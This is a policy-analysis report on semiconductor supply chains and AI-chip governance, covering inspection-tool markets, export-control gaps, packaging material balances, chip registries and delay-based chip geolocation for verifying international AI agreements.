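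The numerators don't quite match either. KLA's $8.9 billion would be 69% of Castellano's market, so the analyst must be crediting KLA with about $0.6 billion more. Henry Fund (2026), a University of Iowa investment fund, puts the revenue of KLA's process-control segment at $10.95 billion for the fiscal year to June 2025. That figure includes service, so dividing it by Castellano's total would inflate KLA's share to 85%.

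An HHI calculated by country is more useful for export controls. KLA and Applied Materials are both American and together have at least 83.6% of Castellano's market, so the country HHI is at least about 7,000, and Onto's sales would raise it further. The United States can regulate most of this industry through domestic companies, but it depends on the Dutch government for EUV and on Taiwan for packaging.

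### Why new suppliers struggle, and what buyers can do without them

KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told an analyst in July that process control is harder to copy than other chipmaking tools because customers buy many different tools in small numbers, while lithography companies sell more units of similar machines (*Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A newcomer has to develop a range of tools, along with the algorithms that separate harmful defects from harmless ones. KLA also has 1,600–1,700 applications engineers who help customers set up the tools, and it learns from its leading-edge customers what the next generation of tools must find. Wallace has an interest in describing the barrier as high, but KLA's rising share supports his claim.

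Inspection and metrology tools are less indispensable than lithography, despite their high barrier to entry. A chipmaker with poor inspection tools can still make chips, but it finds its mistakes later and scraps more wafers. Castellano estimates the loss from one ruined cassette of 25 wafers at $544,000 for TSMC's 3-nanometre process and $338,500 for its 5-nanometre process. A commercial foundry could not absorb many such losses, but a state-backed producer might accept them for years. Cutting off these tools would therefore be more likely to raise that producer's costs and slow its learning than to stop production.

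### KLA's packaging revenue

KLA reports two packaging figures that are easy to confuse, one for all the systems it sells for packaging and one for process control alone.

| Measure | 2025 | Outlook for 2026 | Date of outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packaging systems | About $950 million | Growth in the mid to high teens, or about $1.1 billion | January 2026 |
| Process control only | About $635 million | About $1.0 billion | April 2026 |
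| Process control only | About $635 million | About $1.1 billion | July 2026 |

The first row comes from AlphaStreet, the second from MarketBeat and the third from the July call. KLA now expects its 2026 sales of process control for packaging to match what it forecast in January for all its packaging systems. The remaining $315 million or so of 2025 packaging sales probably came from the businesses KLA acquired with Orbotech in 2019, which make processing machines and equipment for circuit boards and components. KLA expects those businesses to grow by more than 25% in 2026. If their packaging sales grow at that rate, KLA's total packaging sales will be about $1.5 billion.

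Inspection and metrology are still a small part of a packaging line's cost. In April, KLA estimated the market for all advanced packaging equipment at about $13 billion in 2026, so its own process-control tools will account for roughly 8% of that market. Packaging equipment is about 8% of global wafer-equipment spending, which KLA puts in the mid-$150 billion range for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *KLA's 2027 Outlook Places the Wafer-Equipment Market Above $200 Billion* (2026).

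### How much of the tool market serves AI chips

No vendor reports what share of its tools goes to lines that make AI accelerators, but KLA's forecasts allow a rough estimate. KLA sold $8.9 billion of process-control tools in 2025, and with growth of around a quarter, sales should reach about $11 billion in 2026. About $1.1 billion of the 2026 total is for packaging. Higgins expects logic chipmakers and foundries to buy around 65% of the tools sold to chip factories, and most of the rest goes to makers of DRAM, the memory used in HBM.

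| KLA's customers | Sales in 2026 | Share for AI accelerators (assumed) | Sales tied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic and foundry | $6.5 billion | 10–20% | $0.7–1.3 billion |
| DRAM | $3.0 billion | 30–50% | $0.9–1.5 billion |
| Flash memory | $0.4 billion | 0% | 0 |
| Packaging | $1.1 billion | 60–90% | $0.7–1.0 billion |

On these assumptions, between a fifth and a third of KLA's new tools serve AI accelerators. The low figure for logic is Epoch AI's estimate of AI's share of leading-edge wafers. The high figure allows for new tools going mainly to the fastest-growing lines. The DRAM range is the least certain because KLA doesn't say how much of its DRAM business is for HBM, though it names HBM as the main reason for its growth in memory. KLA's sales to South Korea, the main source of HBM, rose 80% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier.

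AI's share of the tools already in factories must be much lower. Quartr reports that KLA has more than 57,000 installed tools with a median life of 24 years, so many of them predate the AI boom by a decade or more. This makes process control less specific to AI than packaging is, and a broad restriction on these tools would mostly affect makers of other chips.

### What vendors know about installed tools

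Vendors have good records of new tools. Each machine has a serial number, and the vendor's engineers normally install it, calibrate it and sign it off with the customer. KLA's average lead time is about twelve months, and 18 to 24 for some products, so it usually knows which company has ordered a tool, and for which site, long before the tool is in use. Packaging tools have shorter lead times, so vendors get less advance notice of where they will be used.

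KLA has a commercial reason to stay in touch with customers after a sale, because it earns more from servicing a tool over its lifetime than from selling it. Service brought in $820 million in the second quarter of 2026, and about 80% of service revenue comes from contracts. KLA says this revenue typically depends on how many systems customers have installed and how heavily they use them. Its service records should therefore show which tools are running and roughly how heavily they are used, at least for tools under contract.

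It is unclear how many of them are. If KLA kept up its second-quarter pace, service would bring in about $58,000 a year for each installed tool, which is little for machines that often cost millions of dollars. KLA probably repairs many of the older tools only occasionally or not at all. The 80% is a share of revenue and could come from a much smaller share of the tools.

Vendors can also trace tools through spare parts. Light sources and optical parts wear out, and a vendor that sends a replacement for a particular serial number has some evidence that the machine still works. But a buyer who wants to avoid notice can get parts elsewhere. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, a reprint of a Nikkei Asia analysis, quotes an industry executive who says Chinese buyers even take consumable parts from one machine to repair others. So when orders stop, the vendor can't tell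 whether the owner has scrapped the tool, found another supplier or started using the tool for parts.

Software could provide a stronger check. A vendor can tie a licence to one machine and make it expire, so that the owner has to renew it. Before renewing, the vendor could require, for example, a visit by an engineer who confirms where the machine is. Licences that never expire offer no such opportunity, and a vendor would have trouble adding an expiry date to the licence for a tool a customer already owns without breaking the contract. Customers would also object that a foreign government could shut down their factories.

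Remote diagnostics would give the most frequent updates. Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Investor presentation summary* (2026) describes a data platform that is moving KLA's service from reacting to faults to predicting them. Predicting faults requires regular data from the machines, but many chipmakers restrict or block outside connections to their tools to protect their process data. A connection also shows only where the data entered the network, and the owner can disguise that location.

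Resale is the main weakness in all these records. Tools have a median life of 24 years, so one tool may have several owners, and brokers and refurbishers run an active second-hand market. The vendor may learn of a sale if the new owner asks for installation or service. US re-export rules can apply to resales, but a broker who ignores them has no reason to tell KLA. Vendors could require approval of every transfer as a condition of the original sale, but this would not cover the tens of thousands of tools already in use.

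Export controls can reduce what vendors know about their customers' fabs. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes how vendors used to help Chinese customers plan facilities, install tools and fix problems on advanced production lines. US rules have restricted that work since October 2022, although support for older chip lines was still legal in November 2024. Engineers who can no longer enter an advanced fab can't report which machines are running there. Cutting off service may slow the fab down, but it also deprives the government of its best source of information about the fabs it most wants to monitor.

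Sales records are a poor substitute for site visits because a delivered machine may not be in use. CSIS cites remarks in July 2024 by the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to absorb all the tools they had bought. Many were probably still waiting to be installed. Estimating Chinese capacity from deliveries alone would have overstated it in 2024, and might have missed a rise in later years as the tools came into use.

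### Shipments through Singapore and Malaysia

China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore in 2025, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than twice as much as in 2024, according to Chinese customs data reported by KrASIA. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017.

Charles Shi, an analyst at Needham, told Nikkei Asia that imports from the region rose mainly because American toolmakers had expanded their factories there, which explains most of the trade without evasion. Lam Research is building up production in Malaysia, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. KLA finished the first phase of a $200 million expansion in Singapore in October 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins*, and a second phase will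 bring the site to 420,000 square feet. When one of these factories ships a tool to China, the vendor knows who receives it.

Customs data are a bad way to track American tools. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had combined revenue of about $18.8 billion from China in fiscal 2025, while China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia came to only $11.1 billion, some of it from other companies. Service revenue accounts for part of the gap, since equipment import data don't include repairs. Shipments from factories in other countries and differences between fiscal and calendar years may account for more. The totals also cover all kinds of chipmaking equipment, so they don't show how many of the machines were for inspection or metrology.

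KLA sold about $4.0 billion of equipment and services to China in calendar 2025, according to the quarterly figures in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue*. China's share of KLA's revenue fell from 43% in fiscal 2024 to 33% in fiscal 2025, and was 24.3% in the first quarter of 2026. KLA reports revenue by shipping destination, so a tool made in Singapore for a fab in Shanghai counts as a sale to China.

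The same accounts put a rough limit on one kind of diversion. If a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia secretly sent a new tool on to China, KLA would record the sale under "Rest of Asia." Sales in that category were $496 million in the nine months to March 2026, up 63% from a year earlier. Most were probably genuine, since chip factories in Southeast Asia are expanding. Even if buyers had diverted all of these tools, the total would have been only 16% of the $3.09 billion that KLA openly sold to China in the same period. The limit doesn't cover second-hand tools, or new ones diverted from Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. Even a few diverted tools could also matter a great deal to an advanced fab that cannot buy them legally.

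### What a tool's location reveals about the chips it inspects

A tool's location is weak evidence of what it inspects, because the same optical system can examine wafers for phone processors, car chips or AI accelerators. KLA attributes its recent Chinese demand mainly to "legacy node" production, meaning older generations of chips, so most of the tools it now sells there are probably not for accelerators.

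The number of tools is also an unreliable guide to output, because fabs choose how often to inspect. Suppose a tool can scan 10,000 wafers a month. If a fab scans every wafer at five stages of production, the tool can support an output of 2,000 wafers a month. If the fab scans only one wafer in five at each stage, the same tool can support 10,000. A fab with an immature process usually inspects more, so a fab with many inspection tools may simply have yield problems.

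Lasertec's monopoly is especially unhelpful for counting chips because its machines inspect masks, and one set of masks can print many thousands of wafers. A record of every EUV mask inspected would show how many designs a company was preparing but almost nothing about how many chips it made. The location of a mask inspection machine is still evidence that the company using it makes EUV masks or expects to, since it would have little other use for the machine.

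Orders for package inspection tools could also give early warning of new packaging lines. If an unfamiliar company ordered dozens of systems for measuring microbumps, it would probably be planning a large line for dense packages. The vendor would know about the order before the line produced anything, but would not know whether the packages were for AI accelerators or for phones and networking equipment.

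The data inside the tool reveal much more than its location does. An operator loads a "recipe" for each product, a file of settings that includes the size and position of the dies. Castellano estimates that a typical 3-nanometre wafer holds around 650 dies. A wafer holds only about 60 dies as large as those in Nvidia's Rubin, so an inspector who could read the recipe would easily tell the two kinds of wafer apart. The tool also logs which wafers it has scanned and when, and counting each scanned wafer once would give a minimum for the number that passed through. But the chipmaker owns the recipes and logs, and the tool's vendor usually sees them only when the chipmaker asks for help.

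## Counting AI chips from packaging records

A packaging plant has commercial reasons to keep careful records, since its suppliers charge for every die and memory stack and its customers pay for working units. A government with access to those records could work out how many AI accelerators the plant had made. Analysts without access have to base the same calculation on estimates, so their results are much less exact.

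### From wafers to chips

To get the number of finished packages, multiply the interposer wafers a plant processes by the packages on each wafer and by the share of packages that work, then add up the results for every type of chip:

$$N = \sum_i W_i \, p_i \, y_i$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of wafers processed for chip type $i$, $p_i$ is the number of packages per wafer and $y_i$ is the packaging yield. Epoch AI estimates CoWoS use by running this calculation in reverse, from chips to wafers.

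Each type needs its own term because packages differ in size. Epoch AI estimates the dimensions of the interposer from the layout of the compute dies and the HBM stacks on top of it, which measure 11 by 11 mm, then works out how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. Two full-size compute dies and eight stacks cover about 2,700 square millimetres, so with some space between them the interposer might measure 55 by 54 mm. If the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, a regular grid holds 16 interposers of that size, but only 14 if they measure 56 by 55 mm. An outsider who underestimates each side by a millimetre could therefore overestimate output by a seventh. The plant's dicing instructions contain the exact number of interposers per wafer.

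Yield is less of a problem. Epoch AI uses yields of 95–99% for CoWoS-S and somewhat less for CoWoS-L. A mask change had fixed CoWoS-L's early problems by late 2024. TSMC's CoWoS yields had passed 98% by May 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*).

The count also depends on the assumed lag between packaging and sale. Epoch AI assumes eight weeks, which puts two-thirds of the packaging for one quarter's sales in the previous quarter, but the true lag could be anywhere from six to ten weeks. The lag would hardly affect an annual total if capacity were constant, but TSMC's monthly capacity grew by about 32,500 wafers during 2025. At that rate, a two-week error changes the year's total by about 15,000 wafers, or 2.3%.

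Packaging records would also include chips that nobody has bought. In April 2025, new US restrictions stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a GPU it had designed for China, and the company wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI converts this to 600,000–700,000 chips. It also cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s, a more powerful model, in stock at the end of 2025. Analysts who work from sales had to add these chips afterwards, using a company disclosure and a press report, whereas the packager would have recorded them when it packaged them.

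### How much a 1% gap matters

Suppose packagers process 600,000 CoWoS wafers in a year, with 16 packages on each wafer and a 98% yield. The figure of 16 is illustrative, and a wafer would hold more packages if the accelerators were smaller.

$$600{,}000 \times 16 \times 0.98 \approx 9.4 \text{ million packages}$$

If 1% of the wafers have no matching output, 6,000 wafers are unexplained, enough for about 94,000 working packages.

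*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. The missing packages could fill more than nine sites of that size. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets a much lower limit and would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The packages from a single wafer could exceed that limit, since a current two-die accelerator is considerably faster than an H100.

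Public estimates are too rough to reveal a 1% gap. The low and high year-end figures that Epoch AI uses for TSMC imply between 600,000 and 690,000 wafers for 2025, or about 7% either side of the midpoint. A 7% error on 600,000 wafers is 42,000 wafers, or about 660,000 packages, which is seven times the number missing. Estimates of logic wafers are no better. In each quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's figure for TSMC's 3-nanometre output was 4–13% higher than the figure from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

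Capacity is also only an upper limit on production, because lines can stand idle. The 13% of CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI could not assign to the four big designers in 2025 is about 84,000 wafers, enough for 1.3 million packages of the size in the example. Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with different inputs and found almost no chance that the four designers had used all the capacity that year. They probably did leave some capacity unused, but whether any of it went to unreported accelerators can't be determined from public data.

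Outsiders can see when capacity doubles or when a large designer moves its orders. A diversion would probably have to reach a tenth of output, or nearly a million packages a year, before analysts could distinguish it from errors in their estimates, and even then they might mistake it for idle lines. Quarterly estimates would be less reliable because they also depend on the assumed lag and on when companies built up their inventories.

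### A material balance for one accelerator

An inspector with access to the plant could do much better by comparing what went in with what came out. For each component $k$, the unexplained quantity $U_k$ is

$$U_k = (B_k + R_k) - (n_k F + S_k + E_k)$$

where $B_k$ is the opening stock, $R_k$ is what the plant received, $n_k$ is the number in each package, $F$ is the number of finished packages, $S_k$ is scrap and $E_k$ is the closing stock, including unfinished work. Nuclear inspectors use the same calculation and call the result "material unaccounted for." They often have to weigh and sample powders and liquids, so small differences are normal. Dies and memory stacks are whole objects, and a careful count of them should balance exactly.

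In a hypothetical case, a plant with no opening stock uses 625 interposer wafers to start 10,000 packages of an accelerator with two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. It finishes 9,800 packages and scraps 200, including 50 that fail after workers attach them to a substrate.

| Component | Per package | Received | In finished packages | In scrap | Left in stock | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
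| Logic dies | 2 | 20,500 | 19,600 | 400 | 500 | 0 |
| HBM stacks | 8 | 82,000 | 78,400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Interposers | 1 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Substrates | 1 | 10,200 | 9,800 | 50 | 350 | 0 |

If the plant reported only 9,700 finished packages, with the same scrap and stock, the balance would be short by 200 dies, 800 stacks, 100 interposers and 100 substrates. A finished package contains these parts in the same proportions, so 100 complete accelerators probably left the plant unrecorded. Other combinations of missing parts suggest other kinds of loss.

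| Discrepancy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only dies missing | Someone removed dies before assembly, perhaps for packaging elsewhere |
| Only HBM missing | Someone removed stacks for resale or for use with other processors |
| Only interposers missing | Unrecorded breakage, or supply to another packaging line |
| Dies, HBM and interposers missing in the ratio 2:8:1, but no substrates | Modules left before the substrate step |
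| All four missing in the ratio 2:8:1:1 | Finished packages left unrecorded |
| More finished packages than the inputs allow | The plant received components that it did not record |
| Nothing missing, but unusually high scrap | Poor yield, or working packages recorded as failures |

Any of these could also be a clerical error. But a single bad entry usually affects only one component, so a shortage of several components in the exact proportions used in a package is harder to explain as a clerical error.

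HBM is the most useful component to check because its makers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, keep their own delivery records. TSMC makes most of the dies and most of the packages, so the records for both are held by one company. Nvidia probably has a third set of HBM records, since Epoch AI assumes that HBM is the main GPU component in Nvidia's stock of raw materials. To hide 94,000 eight-stack packages, a packager would have to explain what happened to about 750,000 stacks that its suppliers could prove they had delivered.

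Inspectors have to count the stock in every building at the same time. With an eight-week process and 600,000 wafers a year, around 92,000 wafers are on the line at any time, enough for 1.4 million packages. If inspectors counted one building on Monday and the next on Tuesday, work that moved between them could be counted twice or missed. A day's production is about 26,000 packages, more than a quarter of the 1% gap.

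### False yield reports

Packagers could hide working chips by reporting them as scrap. If packagers in the example reported a yield of 97% when the true yield was 98%, they could set aside 96,000 good packages a year and every row of the balance would still come to zero.

There is more room to report good dies as failed at the fab, where yields are lower and vary more. Epoch AI puts typical die yields for advanced processes at 50–85%. At a 70% yield, a wafer with 60 large dies has 42 good ones, and the example would need about 457,000 such wafers. Understating the yield by one percentage point would hide about 274,000 good dies, enough for 137,000 packages. A customer who pays by the wafer would notice missing dies, but a foundry and its customer could conceal them together. What counts as "failed" also varies, because designers can sell a partly defective die in a cheaper product with the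 faulty section switched off.

Inspectors therefore have to examine the scrap itself. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that manufacturers send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction, and would forbid salvaging parts without permission. The ban on salvage matters for packaging because a module that fails from one bad connection may still contain good memory.

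Inspectors would not have to retest every reject. If each has a probability $p$ of selection, the chance of picking at least one of $n$ falsely rejected packages is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Aarne and Petrie apply this calculation to detecting tampered chips. If a plant records 1,000 good packages as rejects, testing one in every 1,000 rejects gives a 63% chance of finding at least one of them, and testing one in 200 gives over 99%. The plants in the example would scrap about 192,000 packages a year, so testing one in 200 would mean fewer than 1,000 retests. The method works only if the inspector chooses the sample and the plant has not already swapped the good packages for real failures.

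### Inspection and test logs as a second record

A plant's production managers record what it makes, and its test and inspection equipment separately records the same units. Test logs are better for counting than inspection records because plants test every package but inspect only some. If the final-test log lists 10,000 different units that passed and the plant has declared 9,800, an inspector can ask about the other 200.

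A count taken from the test logs can be too high or too low. A package that fails and then passes on a second attempt appears twice, so each package needs an identifier that lets inspectors count units rather than tests. A plant could also leave packages out of the logs by testing them on a machine disconnected from the main database. Inspectors could partly guard against this by counting the testers. If a final test took ten minutes, for example, one test position could handle at most 144 packages a day, and a plant with 100 positions could test at most 14,400. If the plant logged only 7,000 a day, it would have to explain why it had about twice as many positions as it needed.

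Logs can also help reveal working chips falsely recorded as scrap. Real defects tend to have a physical pattern, such as a cluster near the edge of a wafer or a run of failures after one bonding machine drifts out of alignment. Falsified failures would have to fit these patterns and match the X-ray images of the supposedly faulty bumps. A company that controls every database could still forge all these records, but it would have to keep them consistent across thousands of units and several brands of machine.

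Test records would be harder to forge if a different company did the testing. Aarne and Petrie propose this for a security chip that would monitor an accelerator's activity. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each chip at a randomly assigned site, so that a dishonest manufacturer could not choose one that would help it cheat. The same arrangement could work for whole accelerators, but these expensive parts would need more transport and handling.

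Chipmakers have good reasons to keep test data private. Yields show what a product costs to make, which a customer could use to bargain for a lower price, and failure patterns show a competitor which steps are going badly. Test programs contain details of the customer's design. Even a weekly count of packages by type would give a good idea of Nvidia's sales before the company reported them to investors. TSMC also packages chips for companies that compete with each other, and could lose their business if one customer's data reached another.

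*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that nuclear negotiators faced similar pressure, among other pressures, to protect commercial secrets and national competitiveness when they discussed inspections. States still let inspectors into their nuclear plants, under rules that kept the inspectors from seeing much of the valuable research on centrifuges and weapons.

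A packager could make a similar compromise by reporting monthly totals and keeping the raw logs on site. To detect later changes to the logs, inspectors could take a hash of each day's file, a short code that changes if the data changes. They would open the file only if the totals didn't balance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes this for AI training records. The developer would hand over hashes first and later reveal the data on computers that both sides trust. A hash cannot reveal that a log was false from the start, because it shows only whether the file has changed since the inspector received the code.

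### Proposals to inspect chip plants

Researchers who write about AI treaties have mostly proposed inspecting fabs. Shavit suggested counting chips there because in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below. Cameras would watch the key machines. Packaging plants outnumbered fabs, so once wafers left the fab, each company that held a wafer or die would be responsible for it until it passed to the next company.

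*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a fab's floor area or number of lithography machines to estimate an upper limit on its output. Inspectors could also sample chips partway through production to check for any required security features. The upper limit would be easy to calculate but very loose for AI chips, which used only about a tenth of leading-edge wafers in 2025. A fab could triple its output of AI dies by making fewer phone processors, without changing its floor area or number of lithography machines.

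Other proposals would give inspectors more to do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to enforce a limit on the number of chips or a set of authorised designs, and suggests using satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing permanent staff at the plants that make their security chips, perhaps one person from each major bloc, along with cameras and background checks on employees.

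One argument for starting at production is that data centres are easier to hide than chip plants. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer to track chips from the factory because developers may learn to spread one training run across many sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly argues that records of who has held each chip could still work if developers used many small clusters.

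The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is unusually explicit about packaging. Inspectors would monitor production from the fabrication of HBM and logic dies through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could limit total annual production. A material balance would need almost the same coverage, because it compares deliveries from memory makers and foundries with the packager's output.

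Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that six included some form of production tracking, but only three included inspections of fabs. They considered only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial objections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring by itself. Consent is the harder problem, because Taiwan would have to admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable plants, and TSMC's customers would have to accept that the inspectors might see their products.

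### Whether packaging plants are easier to inspect than fabs

An inspector who wants to count AI chips would have less to sort through at a packaging plant than at a leading-edge fab, because CoWoS lines work almost entirely on AI chips, while leading-edge fabs mostly make other products. AI chips are also easier to recognise during packaging. Scher and colleagues warn that a chip's function is hard to judge from the outside, but they list large amounts of HBM among the features that identify current AI chips. HBM is added during packaging, so a die still on the logic wafer has none. On a packaging line, the HBM stacks are visible beside the processor until resin and a lid cover them, and X-rays can show them afterwards.

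Shavit's concern about the number of packaging plants applies less to AI accelerators now than it did to chips in general in 2023, because TSMC dominates accelerator packaging. But inspectors would still have to track the modules that TSMC sends to other companies to be attached to a substrate.

Watching the gates of a packaging plant would not be enough, because an accelerator package fits in a coat pocket. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving certain missile plants. Scher and colleagues describe how the inspectors only had to check vehicles large enough to carry a missile. For AI chips, inspectors would need cameras and counts inside the building, close to the bonding machines and final testers, where companies are most worried about secrecy.

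Packaging plants are easier to hide than fabs, which is the main disadvantage of relying on them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret fabs for advanced AI chips infeasible today because of their size and complexity. A secret packaging line would need no EUV machines. To make the 94,000 packages in the example, it would need to process only 500 wafers a month, about 0.5% of TSMC's forecast capacity for the end of 2026. It would still need foundry-type equipment to make its own interposers, or a supplier willing to sell them secretly.

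### Undeclared plants and diverted dies

A secret packaging line that gets its parts from other plants leaves evidence there. Its dies have to come from a fab and its memory from an HBM maker, so inspectors who covered both would find deliveries with no matching packaged chips. They would also find dies diverted before packaging, as long as the foundry had counted them honestly. Inspectors who visited only packaging plants would miss these dies, because a die that never arrives does not appear in the packager's records. Packaging plants are the best place to count finished accelerators, but the count has to begin when the dies leave the fab.

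If a country makes its own dies, memory and packages outside the inspection system, no one else's records will show a gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had this problem with nuclear material. Baker found that its earlier inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while under inspection. The agency could ask for special inspections elsewhere, but it rarely used them, and in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation.

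After Iraq, many states agreed to stronger rules, known as Additional Protocols, that made it much easier for inspectors to visit suspect sites. Baker knows of no major failure under this system. Even so, the IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries, and in three of them the investigation began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies. Those agencies would probably find it harder to detect a packaging line that processes 500 wafers a month than a uranium enrichment plant, which can release particles that inspectors detect from some distance away.

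## Identifying each chip and following it after packaging

A material balance can show how many accelerators left a packaging plant, but not where they went. To follow them, a government has to tell each accelerator apart from millions of identical ones and learn when it changes hands. Chipmakers have largely solved the first problem because they need to trace faults, but solving the second depends on the buyers.

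### The identifiers a chip already carries

A die is first identified by its position on a wafer. The fab marks every wafer with a code, and the prober stores each die's test result in a wafer map, a grid of coordinates. Once a saw has separated the dies, the map is useful only if someone can match each die to its original position. Chipmakers therefore often write the position into fuses, tiny circuit links that a tester can permanently change. Six bits cover the 60 or so positions for large dies, five cover the 25 wafers in a standard lot, and 32 distinguish over four billion lots, so 43 fuses are enough.

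Under the HBM standard, each memory stack has a register containing its maker, manufacturing date and serial number, which a packager can read through the stack's test port. After assembly, the packager marks a code on the outside of the package. The board maker then adds its own serial number on a label and usually also in a memory chip on the board.

None of these numbers proves that a particular chip is present, since anyone who knows a number can repeat it. A cryptographic key is much better evidence. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs each have a private key in their fuses, and Nvidia signs a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. The random number is new each time, so an earlier answer will not pass the check.

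| Identifier | What it identifies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer map position | A die, until dicing | Exists only in factory databases |
| Fuse number | A die | Software can repeat it |
| HBM serial number | A memory stack | Hard to read outside a factory |
| Package marking | A finished package | A forger can grind it off and mark it again |
| Board serial number | A board or module | Labels peel off, and packages can move to other boards |
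| Cryptographic key | The die that holds the key | A skilled attacker might extract it |

### Why packaging is the first place to join the records

SEMI, the trade association for chipmaking equipment and materials, publishes the main standards for linking these identifiers. Its E142 standard defines a common format for maps of wafers, substrates and trays, and lets a factory record which position on which wafer a die came from and where on which substrate it was placed. A newer standard, T23, covers tracing single devices between companies. IPC, an electronics trade association, has a similar standard for circuit boards, IPC-1782, which lets the manufacturer and customer choose among several levels of detail.

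Manufacturers keep these records mainly to investigate failures. If accelerators begin to fail in a data centre, an engineer can read their fuses, find that the dies all came from the edge of wafers in one lot, and look for other packages with dies from the same place.

An accelerator can't be registered before packaging because its parts are still separate. The dies are at the foundry, the memory stacks belong to another company, and the packager could combine them in many ways. Once the packager has joined two particular dies to eight particular stacks, nobody can easily replace any of them, so a record of that combination stays accurate for the life of the package. Records made later go out of date more easily, because a repair shop can put a package on a different board and a data centre can move a board to a different server.

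A packager making 9.4 million large accelerators a year, as in the earlier example, would have to link about 113 million components, including interposers and substrates, to the accelerators they go into. At 100 bytes per component, a year's records would take up about 11 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Getting several companies to combine their records is harder than storing them. TSMC knows which dies it used, but an OSAT may attach the module to its substrate, and another company may run the final test. If the chip designer certifies the key only at final test, the full record exists only if all of these companies use the same package number.

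### A chip registry from enrolment to destruction

A registry would extend each chip's factory record to cover everything that happens to the chip afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry, with identity checks on buyers and a chain of custody for chips, as part of a system for halting the largest AI training runs. Export enforcement could use the same design with fewer countries and without the power to halt training runs.

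| Event | Registry entry | What it proves | What depends on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Packager lists the components and public key | A working chip with this key existed on this date | The packager enrols every working package |
| Sale or resale | Seller and buyer both sign | Both agreed to record a transfer | The buyer is genuine, and owners report later sales |
| Periodic check | Chip signs a new random number | The chip still works and someone can reach it | The holder reports the right place and user |
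| Repair | Repairer records the fault and any replacement | The repairer received this chip | The repairer doesn't pass off a working chip as broken |
| Destruction | Witness checks the identity, then destroys the chip | Nobody can use the chip again | The witness is independent |

Enrolment is the most reliable entry in the registry, because the plant's material balance would reveal any package left out. Sales have no similar check. A shell company can sign for a shipment as easily as a real cloud provider can, and the registry will show a complete and correct chain of custody ending at the shell company's rented office.

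An owner could remove chips less conspicuously by reporting them as broken. During a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s, Meta's Llama 3 team recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faulty HBM. That is equivalent to about 9% of the chips in a year, although many of the faults probably didn't require a new chip. The owner of 10,000 accelerators could therefore report a few hundred as dead each year without attracting attention. A registry can prevent most of this by marking a chip as dead only once the repairer has it, but some failed chips can no longer sign anything, so the repairer would have to identify them by their markings or open them up.

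Inspectors can do periodic checks by sampling. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 60 chips picked at random from the registry has a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. The inspector has to challenge each chip's key, because a label on a server doesn't prove which chips are inside.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A signed reply can also give a rough location. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the random number and times the answer. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip's distance from the landmark is at most

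$$d \le \frac{v\,(T - t)}{2}$$

where $v$ is the speed of the signal, $T$ is the measured round trip and $t$ is the shortest time in which the chip could have produced its answer. With a round trip of 10 ms and a negligible $t$, the chip is within 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km.

Indirect cable routes and busy routers add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. Nothing the holder does to the connection can make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it were in Singapore, because the signal would have to arrive early. The holder could make the chip look slightly closer by using radio links, in which signals travel at almost 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would assume that speed and conclude only that the chip was within 1,500 km.

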